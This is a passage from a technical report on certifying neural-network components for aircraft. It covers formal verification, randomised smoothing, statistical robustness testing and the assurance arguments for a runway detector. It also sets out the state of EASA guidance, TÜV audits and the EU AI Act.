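With exact arithmetic and enough time, a complete method always ends with a proof or a counterexample, but in practice it may run out of time.

### Bound propagation

The cheap limit usually comes from bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two ReLUs, and the margin

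m = 1.5 − a − b, where a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x).

The simplest version keeps a separate range for each number. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *m* is at least −0.5, which doesn't prove safety. This lower bound is too low because *a* and *b* can't both be 1 at once. If the program splits the region at x = 0, one of the ReLUs is always 0 in each half, and the bound rises to 0.5.

A better version tracks how each number depends on the input by bounding each ReLU above and below with straight lines. Here a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and b ≤ −0.5x + 0.5. When the program adds these, *x* cancels, so a + b is at most 1 and *m* is at least 0.5. This is the true minimum of *m*, and the program finds it without any splitting.

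In deep networks the lines fit less well, and the overestimate grows from layer to layer. The calculated range may be wider than the true one but never narrower. A proof is therefore reliable, but a failed proof doesn't mean the network has a fault.

### Randomised smoothing

Both methods need the network's parameters, and both slow down as networks grow. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed into a tight certificate in 2019, only needs to run the network:

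1. Make many copies of the image and add normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value.
2. Classify each copy and return the most frequent class.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower confidence limit *p* on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class.

If *p* is above one half, the smoothed output stays the same for every image within an L2 distance of

r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

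where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability *p*. The proof considers the most fragile classifier that gives the top class with probability *p*. Its boundary is flat and lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. If the image moves straight towards the boundary, the top class keeps its majority until the image reaches it.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by 0.003, about three-quarters of one grey level. The radius is too small to cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a distance of 1.73.

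To establish p = 0.99 at 99.9% confidence, the system needs 688 noisy copies that all get the same class. Even 100,000 unanimous copies would raise the radius only to about 1.9. More noise gives a larger radius only if the network can still recognise the image, and a standard deviation of 0.5 is already half the range from black to white.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so an aircraft would have to use that version, which runs the network hundreds of times per frame. Each certificate also has a small chance of being false, which at 99.9% confidence means up to ten in 10,000 on average.

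### From ACAS Xu to current networks

The best-known early subject of exact verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. In 2017, Katz and others used a solver called Reluplex on 45 small networks that reproduce its advice. One property they checked was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Each network has only five inputs, such as the intruder's distance and direction, so a proof can cover a class of encounters instead of only inputs close to one example.

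*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still includes these networks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

The competition is growing quickly. In 2025, eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 report lists 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The sizes of the networks vary widely:

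| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual network on small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

The organisers set these problems, and tools don't solve all of them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change.

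Certified accuracy gives a clearer picture. It is the share of test images for which the network is right and a verifier has proved that no permitted change makes it wrong. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers by methods that make proofs easier. He gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Data and permitted change per value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
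| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

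Even the best of these networks has no certificate for a third of its test images. The figures also depend on the verifier's speed. At two grey levels, the wide CIFAR-10 network looks less robust than the standard one, but if every unresolved image were robust, the wide network would have the higher certified accuracy, 74.6% against 72.6%. The verifier used almost 35 days of computing time on the unresolved cases for all six networks.

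A certifier would also have to trust the verifier, which is a complicated program. Two researchers had an AI programming assistant write Vibecheck, the competition's second-placed tool, over two months. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They also include synthetic problems with known answers to expose faulty tools.

Rounding causes subtler errors, because proofs often assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could prove a property and another could present a counterexample to it without either being marked wrong. In 2026 the organisers removed this tolerance for inputs. They acknowledge that results very close to a boundary can still depend on the computer that runs the network. An applicant would therefore need a proof that allows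 for rounding on the aircraft's own hardware.

### MLEAP's comparison of methods

EASA's MLEAP report uses "stability" for performance on regular inputs and "robustness" for performance on adverse ones, such as rare extremes or deliberate attacks. International standards tend to use "robustness" for both. An applicant who cites a standard should therefore check which inputs it covers.

The MLEAP researchers found that current methods can mostly verify only local properties. They allow for exceptions in systems with few inputs, which fits the results for ACAS Xu. They compared statistical methods, which calculate performance measures on test data; formal methods, which include solvers and bound propagation; and empirical methods, which rely on field trials and expert judgement.

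| Property | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of the trained model | Suitable | Suitable | Usable, with limited confidence |
| Robustness in rare, extreme cases | Suitable | Usable together with statistical methods | Usable for very specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Which states the system can reach | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Scaling to large problems | Possible by sampling | Possible locally | Needs human involvement |

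The researchers made this assessment before trying the methods on examples from aviation, space, cars and healthcare, so it records expert judgement rather than measured success rates. They concluded that EASA's requirements on stability and robustness can be applied, and that developers should combine methods. In 2024, most formal tools were still academic, and only a few industrial products were emerging.

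### From test images to operation

A local certificate covers the neighbourhood of one image, and the image a camera records on the next landing will almost certainly lie outside all the certified neighbourhoods. If sensor noise alone changes each pixel value by about two grey levels between photographs of the same scene, the L2 distance between them is about 3, well beyond the smoothing radius of 1.16. Developers can instead test robustness on a random sample of images and infer how robust the model is across the population, as they do with ordinary errors.

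Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, define adversarial risk as the probability that the model classifies an input correctly but a given attack then makes it wrong. An attack program has settings, such as its number of steps. The developer can't control an attacker's choice, so the test has to cover the most harmful setting:

1. Choose a maximum risk α and a maximum probability ζ of passing an unsafe model.
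2. Attack a random sample of *n* images under one setting and count the successes.
3. Calculate a p-value, which limits how likely so few successes would be if the true risk were above α.
4. Search the other settings for the one with the highest p-value, and pass the model only if that value is at most ζ.

Feng and colleagues applied the method to nine ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 images, α = 10% and ζ = 5%. By their formula, a model passes if the most harmful setting succeeds on no more than 80 images. Vision transformers were generally more robust than the older residual networks, and large models more than small ones. For a limit of one in 10,000, the formula requires 29,956 independent examples without a successful attack, as many as the ordinary performance test requires.

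The search step weakens the guarantee in practice. Each setting requires a new attack on the whole sample, so the program tries only some settings. It then averages their p-values, although the test requires the maximum. The proof compensates with a threshold stricter than 5%, but the size of that correction depends on constants that a user would have to estimate.

The guarantee also covers only the named attack, and a better attack may succeed where this one failed. Adversarial risk leaves out images that the model gets wrong without any attack, so a model that misclassifies every image has an adversarial risk of 0 and would pass. Certifiers would need to add the ordinary error rate to obtain the total risk under attack.

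*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stricter definition, under which a model is globally robust if every input with at least a stated confidence score keeps its class under any change within a stated distance. The definition has to exclude less confident inputs because a classifier that was robust everywhere would give every image the same class.

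Nobody can check every input of a large network, so Blohm and colleagues bound the proportion of inputs that violate their guarantee. For each sampled image, they record the model's confidence and the distance to the nearest change of class that a chosen tool finds. For any confidence level, the guaranteed distance is the shortest distance among images at or above that level. Because the analysis uses only these two numbers, the required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the network or the image.

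In their main experiments they sampled 989,534 images. With 99% confidence, fewer than 1% of images at or above any given confidence level fall short of the guaranteed distance. This holds for every confidence level that at least 1% of images reach. About 46,000 images would have been enough if they had fixed one confidence level and one distance in advance, so most of the sample is needed to cover every combination at once.

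Blohm and colleagues tested the guarantees on fresh images in 230 runs with 40 networks, the largest of which had 9.5 million parameters. The results were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs. Some of the exceptions probably arose because the researchers had made the samples by adding noise to existing photographs rather than using new ones.

The method is sensitive to a mismatch of this kind. By their formula, if the total variation distance between the sampled and operating distributions is 0.1%, the limit on exceptions rises from 1% to about 12%. At a distance of 0.5%, the limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

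The result also depends on the tool that measures each distance. Blohm and colleagues used an attack program on 989,534 images, but such a program can miss a closer input that changes the class and so overstate robustness. They also used bound propagation, which is slower but never overstates robustness, with 31,635 images and a limit of 5%. Both versions establish only that the model's answer is stable, so a confident wrong answer can count as robust.

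### Pixel changes and physical conditions

The usual certificates assume that harmful changes are small when measured pixel by pixel, but the changes caused by fog are large. If fog shifts every value in a 224 by 224 image by 0.1, the L2 distance is about 39, more than 30 times the smoothing radius in the example. Certifying a radius of 39 with p = 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation of almost 17, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

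An L∞ region with a radius of 0.1 would include that foggy image, but it would also include a vast number of patterns that no camera could produce. A failure on any one of them would prevent a proof.

Developers can avoid both problems by describing a physical change with a few parameters and verifying the model over the whole range of those parameters. One set of competition problems concerns movements of an indoor camera, but the certified movements are tiny, such as 10 micrometres forward or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. For comparison, an aircraft landing at 70 metres a second travels 10 micrometres in about a seventh of a microsecond.

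Another approach joins the network to an image generator. The verifier varies the generator's few inputs, such as an aircraft's position on a taxiway, instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers every image the generator can produce from inputs in the chosen range, but real images may lie outside that set.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, apply the idea to steering in a driving simulator. They trained small networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs, to steer from camera images on a highway and on an urban main road. For each road, one network learned in clear conditions only and the other in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. At points along each route, the simulator rendered a clear image and a disturbed image from the same position. The verified images are blends of the two:

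x(s) = x_clear + s(x_disturbed − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

The verifier has to consider only one number, *s*. It divides the range of *s* into 16 parts, bounds the steering change in each, and takes the largest bound. Ghalan and colleagues average this bound along the route and compare the average with a tolerance. At 20 miles an hour, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees held for 1.85 seconds would carry the car across the 0.67 metres between it and the edge of its lane.

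| Network | Condition | Highway: driven, verified | Urban road: driven, verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear only | Fog | Pass, yes | Fail, no |
| Clear only | Night | Fail, no | Fail, no |
| Clear only | Low sun | Fail, no | Fail, no |
| Mixed | Fog | Pass, yes | Pass, no |
| Mixed | Night | Pass, yes | Pass, no |
| Mixed | Low sun | Pass, yes | Pass, yes |

No network that passed verification left its lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds using the highway drives, which makes the agreement on the highway weaker evidence. They kept the same value for the urban road, where the verification and driving results agreed in four of the six cases. In the other two, verification was stricter because it let the disturbance vary independently from point to point, whereas the simulator applied one strength to the whole route.

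Ghalan and colleagues emphasise failures at intermediate strengths. On the urban road in low sun, the clear-trained network's average steering change was 37% of the tolerance at full strength but 187% at s = 0.6, so a check at full strength alone would have passed it. They use the intermediate result to explain why the network left its lane, but they ran the drives at full strength, where the calculated error was well within the tolerance. The criterion therefore did not detect the cause of that failure, and the intermediate failures still need to be tested by driving.

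They also point out that ten strengths at each of 133 positions make 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to test by driving. But because the criterion is an average, the worst combination consists of the worst strength at each position, and running the network on 1,330 blended images would find it. The advantage of verification over running those images is that it also covers the strengths between the ten.

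Blended images may not match real intermediate conditions either. Suppose dense fog lets through 81% of the light from a nearby object and 25% from a distant one. Fog half as dense would let through 90% and 50%. A blend matches the nearby object at s = 0.53 and the distant one at s = 0.67, so no single blend reproduces the whole scene. Developers could reduce this error by rendering the scene at several fog densities and verifying the blends between each adjacent pair.

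This is still a useful advance because the proof covers a condition that drivers meet rather than an arbitrary set of pixel changes. The proof can't cover a change that nobody has modelled. Ghalan and colleagues left out rain because the simulator draws it randomly, and a new runway marking would need its own description.

### When the right answer should change

A prediction can be certified as stable and still be wrong. Certified accuracy, which is measured on labelled test images, excludes such predictions. In operation nobody has the label, so a certificate computed during flight can establish only that the prediction is stable.

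A model can be too stable, giving the same answer when a change in the input should alter it. Suppose an airport paints a large cross on a closed runway, and from a distance the cross covers four pixels. If the cross changes each of their 12 colour values by 0.3, the L2 distance between the images with and without it is 1.04. If a detector has a certified radius of 1.16 around the image without the cross, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same answer for both images and so can't respond to the cross.

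Developers can avoid this by choosing the permitted changes according to their meaning. They might require the same answer under dust and sensor noise but a different one when a cross appears. Such a requirement is harder to write than a distance, and developers have to anticipate changes that should alter the answer, such as the cross.

### The cost in accuracy

Training for robustness often reduces accuracy on unchanged inputs. Networks trained in the ordinary way routinely exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 84% for the certified network at two grey levels and 57% at eight. Feng and colleagues also found that models trained to resist attacks were more robust but noticeably less accurate. A runway detector trained to resist rare attacks might therefore miss more runways on ordinary flights.

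The conflict between accuracy and robustness can sometimes be avoided. If any two real images that require different answers are more than 2*r* apart, a classifier could give each new image the answer of the nearest real one and be both correct and robust up to distance *r*. This shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training can find it from a limited number of examples.

A system in operation could also accept an output only when a verifier has certified it, and otherwise use a fallback. With the standard-width CIFAR-10 network at two grey levels, such a system would reject about a fifth of the correct answers, even with 1,000 seconds to check each image.

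## Combining the guarantees into a case for certification

A certifier cannot judge whether a product is acceptable from any one of the guarantees alone. The applicant needs an assurance argument, which uses evidence and stated assumptions to support the claim that a system is acceptable for a given use. For the runway detector, the claim is that it will miss the runway on at most one approach in 10,000 and that the aircraft is safe enough at that rate.

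### The runway argument in full

This version of the argument allows for some change after the test: any operating condition may become up to twice as frequent.

| Step | Claim | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The detector on the aircraft is the one that developers tested | Proved, if they test the installed file on the aircraft's type of computer |
| 2 | Each test approach is an independent draw from a stated test distribution | Assumed, with support from sampling records |
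| 3 | No information about the test approaches reached the people who built the detector | Assumed, but easy to believe if the testers drew them after training |
| 4 | The labels reveal every miss | Statistically supported if someone rechecks a random sample of labels, otherwise assumed |
| 5 | The detector misses at most one runway in 20,000 approaches from the test distribution | Statistically supported at 95% confidence by about 59,900 approaches without a miss |
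| 6 | No condition, listed or unlisted, is more than twice as frequent in operation as in the test | Assumed, with support from operational records for the listed conditions |
| 7 | If no condition is more than twice as frequent, the miss rate at most doubles | Proved |
| 8 | The detector misses at most one runway in 10,000 approaches in operation | Follows from the steps above |
| 9 | At that rate, with its backups, the aircraft is safe enough | Assumed, on the strength of the safety assessment |

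The two proofs establish the identity of a file and a piece of arithmetic, but not how well the detector finds runways. The test measures that, and we can apply its result to operation only by relying on the assumptions.

The data guarantee supports the claims about sampling, labels and frequencies, and the performance guarantee supplies the miss rate. The case doesn't use the learning guarantee, because the test directly puts an upper bound on the finished detector's risk. Training records still help, since they show which landings the developers used.

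Robustness matters if images in service may differ slightly from any in the test, for example because of dust on the lens. Suppose every image in service is one from the test distribution with at most a stated amount of dust added. Developers can then count a test approach as a miss if any permitted amount of dust would make the network miss the runway, and the rest of the argument stays the same. But they would need a proof of robustness for each of the 59,900 approaches. In experiments for the 2026 verification competition, the best network had such proofs for only two-thirds of its test images. The extended argument is therefore realistic only for changes that a few physical parameters can describe.

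### What each allowance costs

The miss rate in operation must be no more than one in 10,000 and may be double the rate in testing, so the test has to show a rate of at most one in 20,000. Under the exact bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 59,900 approaches without a miss. Xwing's cargo airline, with 400 flights a week, would need almost three years to collect them.

Real labels contain mistakes, and some approaches will take place in conditions that the test did not cover. Let *a* be the rate at which the detector disagrees with the labels in the test, *b* the rate of wrong labels, and η the share of operation in conditions that are more than twice as frequent as in the test or were missing from it. Then

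R_D ≤ 2(*a* + *b*) + η.

Each allowance uses up part of the permitted rate, so the test has to be stricter:

| What the argument allows for | What the test must show | Approaches without a disagreement | Time at 400 a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unlucky sample | *a* at most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.4 years |
| Conditions up to twice as frequent | *a* at most 1 in 20,000 | 59,900 | 2.9 years |
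| Wrong labels as well | *a* and *b* each at most 1 in 40,000 | 147,600, and as many checked labels | 7.1 years |
| Untested conditions on 1 approach in 50,000 as well | *a* and *b* each at most 1 in 50,000 | 184,400, and as many checked labels | 8.8 years |

The last two rows give 97.5% confidence to each of the two rates, so that the overall confidence remains 95%.

A longer test is also harder to pass. Even with perfect labels, a detector that misses one runway in 200,000, which is 20 times better than the requirement, has a 74% chance of completing 59,900 approaches without a miss and about a 40% chance of completing 184,400.

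The quickest way to reduce the number of approaches required is through the labels. If the aircraft's recorded position reliably shows whether a runway should be in view, hardly any of the permitted rate has to be reserved for label errors, and the requirement falls back towards 60,000 approaches. But the certifier then has to accept an argument about the accuracy of the positioning equipment instead of a sample of checked labels.

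### How confidence levels combine

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several statistical claims is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, whether or not the errors are related. Two claims at 95% confidence therefore hold together with at least 90% confidence, but the joint confidence of twenty such claims could be zero.

Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the claims keeps the chance that any of them is wrong within 5%. With three claims, each needs 98.3% confidence, which takes only 37% more examples per claim than 95% confidence. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) recommends this rule, known as the Bonferroni correction, for audits that check several performance requirements on the same data.

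The correction is stricter than necessary when the certifier fixes every limit in advance and approves the product only if it passes every test. If a detector breaks the overall requirement, at least one of its rates must exceed that rate's limit. The detector then has at most a 5% chance of passing the test of that rate, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. With this rule, 95% confidence in each test is enough, and the 147,600 approaches in the table fall to 119,800. A test of 20 separate conditions, each with a limit of one miss in 10,000, takes about 600,000 approaches instead of 1.2 million. Developers still need the correction if they want to rely on some of the limits after other tests have failed, for instance by using the detector only in the conditions where it passed.

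None of this works for the claim that no condition is more than twice as frequent in operation. A confidence level is how often a sampling procedure gives a true result, and nobody drew a sample to establish this claim. Suppose a certifier is 90% sure of it. Even an endless test without a miss would leave the whole argument at 90%, because the argument gives no limit if the claim is false. The certifier also can't multiply 90% by 95% and report 85.5% confidence, because the 90% expresses an opinion and the 95% describes random sampling.

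The case is more informative if it shows what happens when an assumption fails. If some conditions are ten times as frequent as in the test, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to one in 2,000. If smoke that the test never covered occurs on one approach in 1,000, the bound rises to 11 times the permitted rate. A certifier can see from these figures which assumption deserves the most attention.

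An operator can also enforce part of the assumption. If snow made up 5% of the test approaches, the airline could stop using the detector in snow whenever snow exceeds 10% of approaches. Such a rule works only for recorded conditions.

### Which guarantee is achievable

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, reach a similar view of what a certifier can hope for. They distinguish three guarantees:

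- A deterministic guarantee rules out failures altogether.
- A probabilistic guarantee limits the probability of failure, with no further qualification.
- A statistical guarantee limits the probability of error to ε, and holds with confidence 1 − δ.

They consider the deterministic guarantee infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain, and they know of no practical method for a tight probabilistic one. That leaves the statistical guarantee, which has the same form as the claim about the runway detector's miss rate.

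Bensalem and colleagues don't expect any neural network to be free of faults, since failures are too easy to find. They doubt that even a statistical guarantee is possible for any network by itself, and propose certifying a network together with a runtime monitor.

The monitor groups recorded decisions by the features that the network computed and draws a box around each group. Some boxes contain good decisions and others bad ones. In operation, the monitor accepts a decision that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box. One part of the guarantee limits the error rate inside each box, using the examples that fall there. The other limits the probability that a future input falls outside every box that has a clear verdict. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two parts to future work.

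If *w*ₖ is the probability that an input falls in good box *k*, and *e*ₖ is the error rate there, then the probability of accepting a wrong output is Σ *w*ₖ*e*ₖ, which is at most the highest error rate in any good box. But the monitor relies on each box separately, so the developers must correct for the number of boxes. With 100 good boxes and a limit of one error in 10,000 in each, they would need about 76,000 error-free examples per box, or 7.6 million in total.

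Testing the network and monitor as one system takes far less effort. If testers run both on 30,000 approaches and the monitor never accepts a wrong output, the same limit holds on average over operation. The boxes may still help engineers find where the network fails. Whichever method they choose, they must test on new examples, because a box drawn around decisions already known to be good will naturally contain good ones.

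An applicant would also have to report the rejection rate because, as Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge, a monitor that rejects everything is safe but useless.

Their paper is also relevant to the final step of the runway argument, from the detector to the aircraft. An average error rate for the network is enough to analyze the whole system only if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere. Otherwise, the analysis needs an error limit for the particular input. For example, low sun that hides the runway from the camera may also impair the pilot who is meant to take over, so an average rate could make the pilot seem a more reliable backup than they are.

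### Evidence at every stage or a decisive test

EASA collects evidence throughout development, following the W-shaped process. In a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions that an authority might ask an applicant. One group covers all four guarantees, with questions about how the applicant selected, labelled and protected the data, whether the data are representative, and how the applicant verified the model's performance, generalisation and robustness.

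EASA gives several reasons for looking beyond the finished model. Developers can't trace a learned model's behaviour to requirements, and that behaviour may change with the operating context, poor data or an update. People may also trust the output too much or too little. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, so the applicant has to show that the human's role is realistic in abnormal situations too.

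According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers who certify conventional software examine how it behaves when equipment fails, inputs are invalid or sensor data is degraded. These events are rare in a random sample of flights, so high average accuracy is weak evidence that a model handles them well.

Nessler and colleagues rely mainly on statistical testing. They argue that nobody can predict analytically what training a large network will produce, so only tests on the trained model can establish its accuracy, fairness or robustness. They also want risk analysts to start from the acceptable risk and derive the failure rate that the model must achieve, whereas analysts in conventional engineering usually take the likelihood of a failure as given and work out the risk.

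They most sharply criticize rules about training data, calling such rules "at best futile and at worst counterproductive". Training doesn't give every example equal influence, so a representative training set doesn't ensure a fair or accurate model. Developers should be free to add artificial examples, or to repeat difficult ones, if the resulting model passes the test.

Training data need not contain conditions in the same proportions as in operation. A rule requiring an exact match would stop developers from adding approaches in night fog, even though these would probably improve the detector. EASA's objectives are more flexible because applicants set the data requirements themselves and can state how they weight rare conditions.

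Their argument is weaker for completeness, because a random test includes few examples of rare conditions. Even 59,900 approaches without a miss, about 60 of them in night fog, would show only that the detector misses fewer than 5% of runways in such fog. If a certifier also learns that the training data contained no night fog, they have a specific reason for concern that the test can't settle. In such cases, evidence about the data adds to what the test shows.

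We can also compare the two schemes using EASA's treatment of software tools. A tool used in safety-related work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. We could regard training as a tool whose output is the model. Testing the model on a sample of approaches verifies that output statistically but not fully, so by analogy EASA has grounds to examine the training as well.

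How far the safety case can rely on testing depends mostly on the permitted failure rate. If the limit is one miss in 10,000, a few years of flights can establish the rate. Evidence about earlier stages then matters mainly where it supports a step of the argument, such as the independence of the test set. If the limit is one failure in a billion, neither a feasible test nor evidence from every stage can establish the rate, so the safety case has to depend on backups.

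Nessler and colleagues accept that random tests can miss an attacker's inputs, which random sampling would almost never produce, and they regard certification under distribution shift as unsolved. They also limit their scheme mainly to models that stay fixed after approval, because developers who release updates in quick succession can't test each version as thoroughly as the first, even though any change may make the model worse.

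### What auditors have found

TÜV AUSTRIA has built an audit catalogue around the idea of a decisive test. It began developing the catalogue in 2019 with Johannes Kepler University Linz and published a first version in 2021. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the current version. Several of them work for TÜV AUSTRIA or for a joint venture that develops and supports its audits, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

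The catalogue covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional requirements have 13 sections, from the system's purpose to its operation and documentation. Auditors check where the data came from and whether the developers can reproduce the training. They also ask developers to define unfamiliar situations in advance and to test, on separate data, whether the system detects them. In practice, the catalogue is therefore closer to EASA's approach than the position paper by Nessler and colleagues might suggest.

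A central document in the audit defines the application domain by describing the intended use, the technical requirements for inputs, and a procedure for drawing random examples. Schweighofer and colleagues show why the procedure matters with a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, where 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If testers draw parts at random, the system can reach 80% accuracy even if it misjudges every red part. If they draw equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy means that the system judged at least 60% of the red parts correctly.

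Readers may interpret such a description differently. Schweighofer and colleagues resolve this by asking how an average informed user would understand it, a test they take from product liability law. This may be adequate when the requirement is 90% accuracy. But if informed users disagree about whether smoke belongs to the domain, and smoke occurs on one approach in 1,000, the disputed cases are ten times as frequent as the misses the runway detector is permitted.

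The audits found mistakes at every stage. Many of them would break a particular step of an assurance argument:

| Reported mistake | What it undermines |
| --- | --- |
| Developers train and test on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, then sell the system across Europe | The claim that operation resembles the test |
| They imitate difficult conditions with image filters and never record the real ones | The same claim |
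| They put frames from one video in both the training and test sets | The independence of the test |
| They normalise the data before dividing it into sets | The secrecy of the test set |
| They use too few test examples | The confidence in the measured error rate |
| They report overall accuracy but not how many faults the system misses | The link between the measured quantity and the harm |
| They keep no record of when the fallback took over | The ability to notice that conditions have changed |

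Schweighofer and colleagues don't report how often each mistake occurred or which systems had it, so the list shows only what can go wrong in commercial practice.

Leakage between training and test data can be hard to spot. In one illustration, developers collect recordings of each bird species from a different source, and each source uses its own audio format. The model can learn to recognise the format instead of the song. It will then do well on a test set from the same sources but fail on new recordings in a single format.

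For example, the first version of a well-known study on detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays divided 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at random, with 80% for training and 20% for validation. Many patients therefore had images in both sets. If a patient had four images and one was in the validation set, there was a 99% chance that at least one of the others was in the training set. The researchers later divided the data by patient, and the measured performance fell.

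Results from small test sets can also be misleading. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and a system gets 94 of 100 examples right. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least this well 11.7% of the time, so the result fails a test at the 5% level. If the system gets 188 of 200 right, the measured accuracy is the same, but the probability falls to 3.2% and the system passes.

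A TÜV AUSTRIA certificate does not establish compliance with European law. Schweighofer and colleagues state that the scheme is not accredited and is not the conformity assessment that the EU AI Act requires, though they expect the scheme to satisfy the coming standards.

### Rules in force and rules in draft

For learned components on aircraft, the AI-specific material from EASA consists of guidance and proposals:

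| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | AI that assists people or works with them |
| EASA's notice of proposed amendment 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025, with comments closed and replies pending | General specifications for the same kinds of AI |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August | Adds advanced automation and further AI techniques |
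| ARP6983/ED-324 | In preparation | Industry process standard for machine learning in aviation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

The November 2025 proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had ended in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. Until both are final, applicants and authorities have to agree on methods project by project.

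In June 2026, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and systems that reason with explicit symbols. The draft also covers Level 3 AI, or advanced automation, in which a human may be remote or absent. An autonomous cargo aircraft could be Level 3, while a runway detector that only advised a pilot would be Level 1.

The standard ARP6983/ED-324 is the work of WG-114/G-34, a joint group of SAE, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics. Waller's presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the group among EASA's partners. If the authorities recognise the standard, it could play a role for learned components similar to that of DO-178C for conventional code.

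The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for their purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article sets an error rate, a sample size or a confidence level.

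An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as the response to those requirements. An applicant with a runway detector will therefore have to satisfy aviation specifications rather than Articles 10 and 15 themselves.

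For products that come directly under the Act, much depends on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. When Schweighofer and colleagues wrote in September 2025, the standards were unfinished and no detailed scheme for assessing conformity existed. They pointed out that nobody had defined exactly what "representative" means for data such as images. They propose sampling at random according to a written definition of the domain. This would give Article 10 a testable meaning for test data, but it leaves open what the article requires of training data.

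### Approvals so far

A traffic-detection system from Daedalean, EASA's partner in the first joint reports, has been a leading candidate for approval on aircraft. Its neural network looks for aircraft, birds and other hazards in camera images and alerts the pilot. According to the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the version for fixed-wing aircraft adds a check alongside existing traffic-avoidance equipment. This limits the harm if the network misses something.

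The expected date of approval has slipped repeatedly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported hopes for early 2025. In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits and that the company expected certification by the end of the year.

In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to approve a runway overrun warning system first, followed by a traffic detector. In October 2025, AOPA still described the traffic detector as undergoing certification.

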